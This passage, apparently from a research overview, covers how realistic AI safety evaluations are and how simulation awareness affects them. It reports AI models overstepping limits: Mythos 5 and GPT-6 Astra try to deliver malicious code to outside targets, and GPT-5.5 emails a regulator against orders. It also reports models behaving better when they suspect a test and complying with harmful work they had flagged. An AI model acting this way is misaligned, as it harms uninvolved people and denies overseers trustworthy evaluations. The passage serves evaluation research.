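3. The auditor revises it, and another copy of the tested model picks the more realistic version. This happens twice for each of the four.
4. The four winners compete in pairs, and the overall winner goes into the conversation.

The second method, DISH, runs the model inside the actual software it would use as a coding agent, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages going in and out. To measure realism, the researchers paired each test transcript with a real one and asked a copy of the tested model which of the two looked more realistic. A score of 50% would mean that the copy chose the test transcripts as often as the real ones.

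| Model | Basic Petri, all scenarios | With critique refinement | Basic Petri, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the methods gave the best scores on the coding scenarios, but every score was still far below 50%. To rule out cues in the task, Ahlqvist and colleagues also started simulations with the first message from 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each simulation with the original session. Even then, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The gap was much larger than the April study found for ordinary tasks. The later study tested newer models and compared each recreation with the original session, which may have made differences easier to spot.

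Most importantly for ratings, greater realism changed what the models did. In the basic scenarios, the harm was often obvious and Sonnet 4.6 refused to help. In the realistic versions, the harm was often part of routine work for a plausible employer, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often, even when it had identified the problem in its reasoning. Raters who saw only the basic versions would reward the refusals without seeing that the model was more likely to help in realistic situations.

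GPT-5.5 changed in the opposite direction. Much of its worrying behaviour in the basic scenarios was drastic, such as emailing a regulator when it had been bluntly ordered to ignore wrongdoing and had nobody else to tell. The realistic scenarios didn't create that situation, and it raised its concerns through normal channels. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage almost to zero.

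Making a scenario more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the conversation followed the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Its critiques took the scenario's specific goal into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for critiques by Opus 4.8. A developer who wants ratings of a particular hazard therefore needs to check that the revised scenarios still contain it.

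The method may partly have learned what the tested model rates as realistic, because copies of that model suggested the improvements, chose the winners and judged the results. As with people's realism ratings, a high realism score would not prove that behaviour carries over to deployment. Proving that would require comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as in OpenAI's simulations.

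### When a model thinks its surroundings are fake

A model may behave worse than usual if it believes it is in a simulation, because its actions seem to have no real consequences, and better than usual if it believes someone is testing its alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures "simulation awareness" separately from evaluation awareness.

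Their November report for the UK AI Security Institute follows a real incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real person's open-source project outside the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which a similar attack was possible. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Three newer Anthropic models each did so in 1% of runs or fewer. But those three were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

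GPT-6 Astra's results have the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that tool results were fabricated, so it might have attacked less often if it had thought the targets were real. An earlier report on the same exercises, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), describes attempts to make the simulation more convincing. The team gave the auditor tools for calculating details it had got wrong, such as the long codes that identify files, and had it rewrite results when the model spotted a mistake. GPT-6 Astra still found real errors, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA. It also reported errors that didn't exist, once claiming that a 64-character code had 63 characters and was therefore probably fake.

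A model's statement that its surroundings are fake is weak evidence that they are fake, or that this belief caused its behaviour. Mythos 5 made such statements about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also report that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

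Asking a model about its situation doesn't reliably show how it will act either. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident and added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, for example that the project's owner was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once about four had been added, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Ratings of what a model says it should do might therefore be poor predictors of what it does during a long task.

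Small changes to a scenario can also have large effects. The exercises listed which networks the model could attack. Souly and colleagues took the ten exercises that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to misbehave in early tests and added a sentence stating that anything not listed was off limits. The model tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it. Real instructions vary, and a generator that always included such a sentence would make the model look much safer than one that never did.

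Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September report on the cybersecurity exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol. Simulation awareness may explain part of the second result, and the institute had turned off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. But both results could be accurate, because a sample of ordinary coding tasks would contain few cases in which an agent has failed at a security challenge and can reach outside systems.
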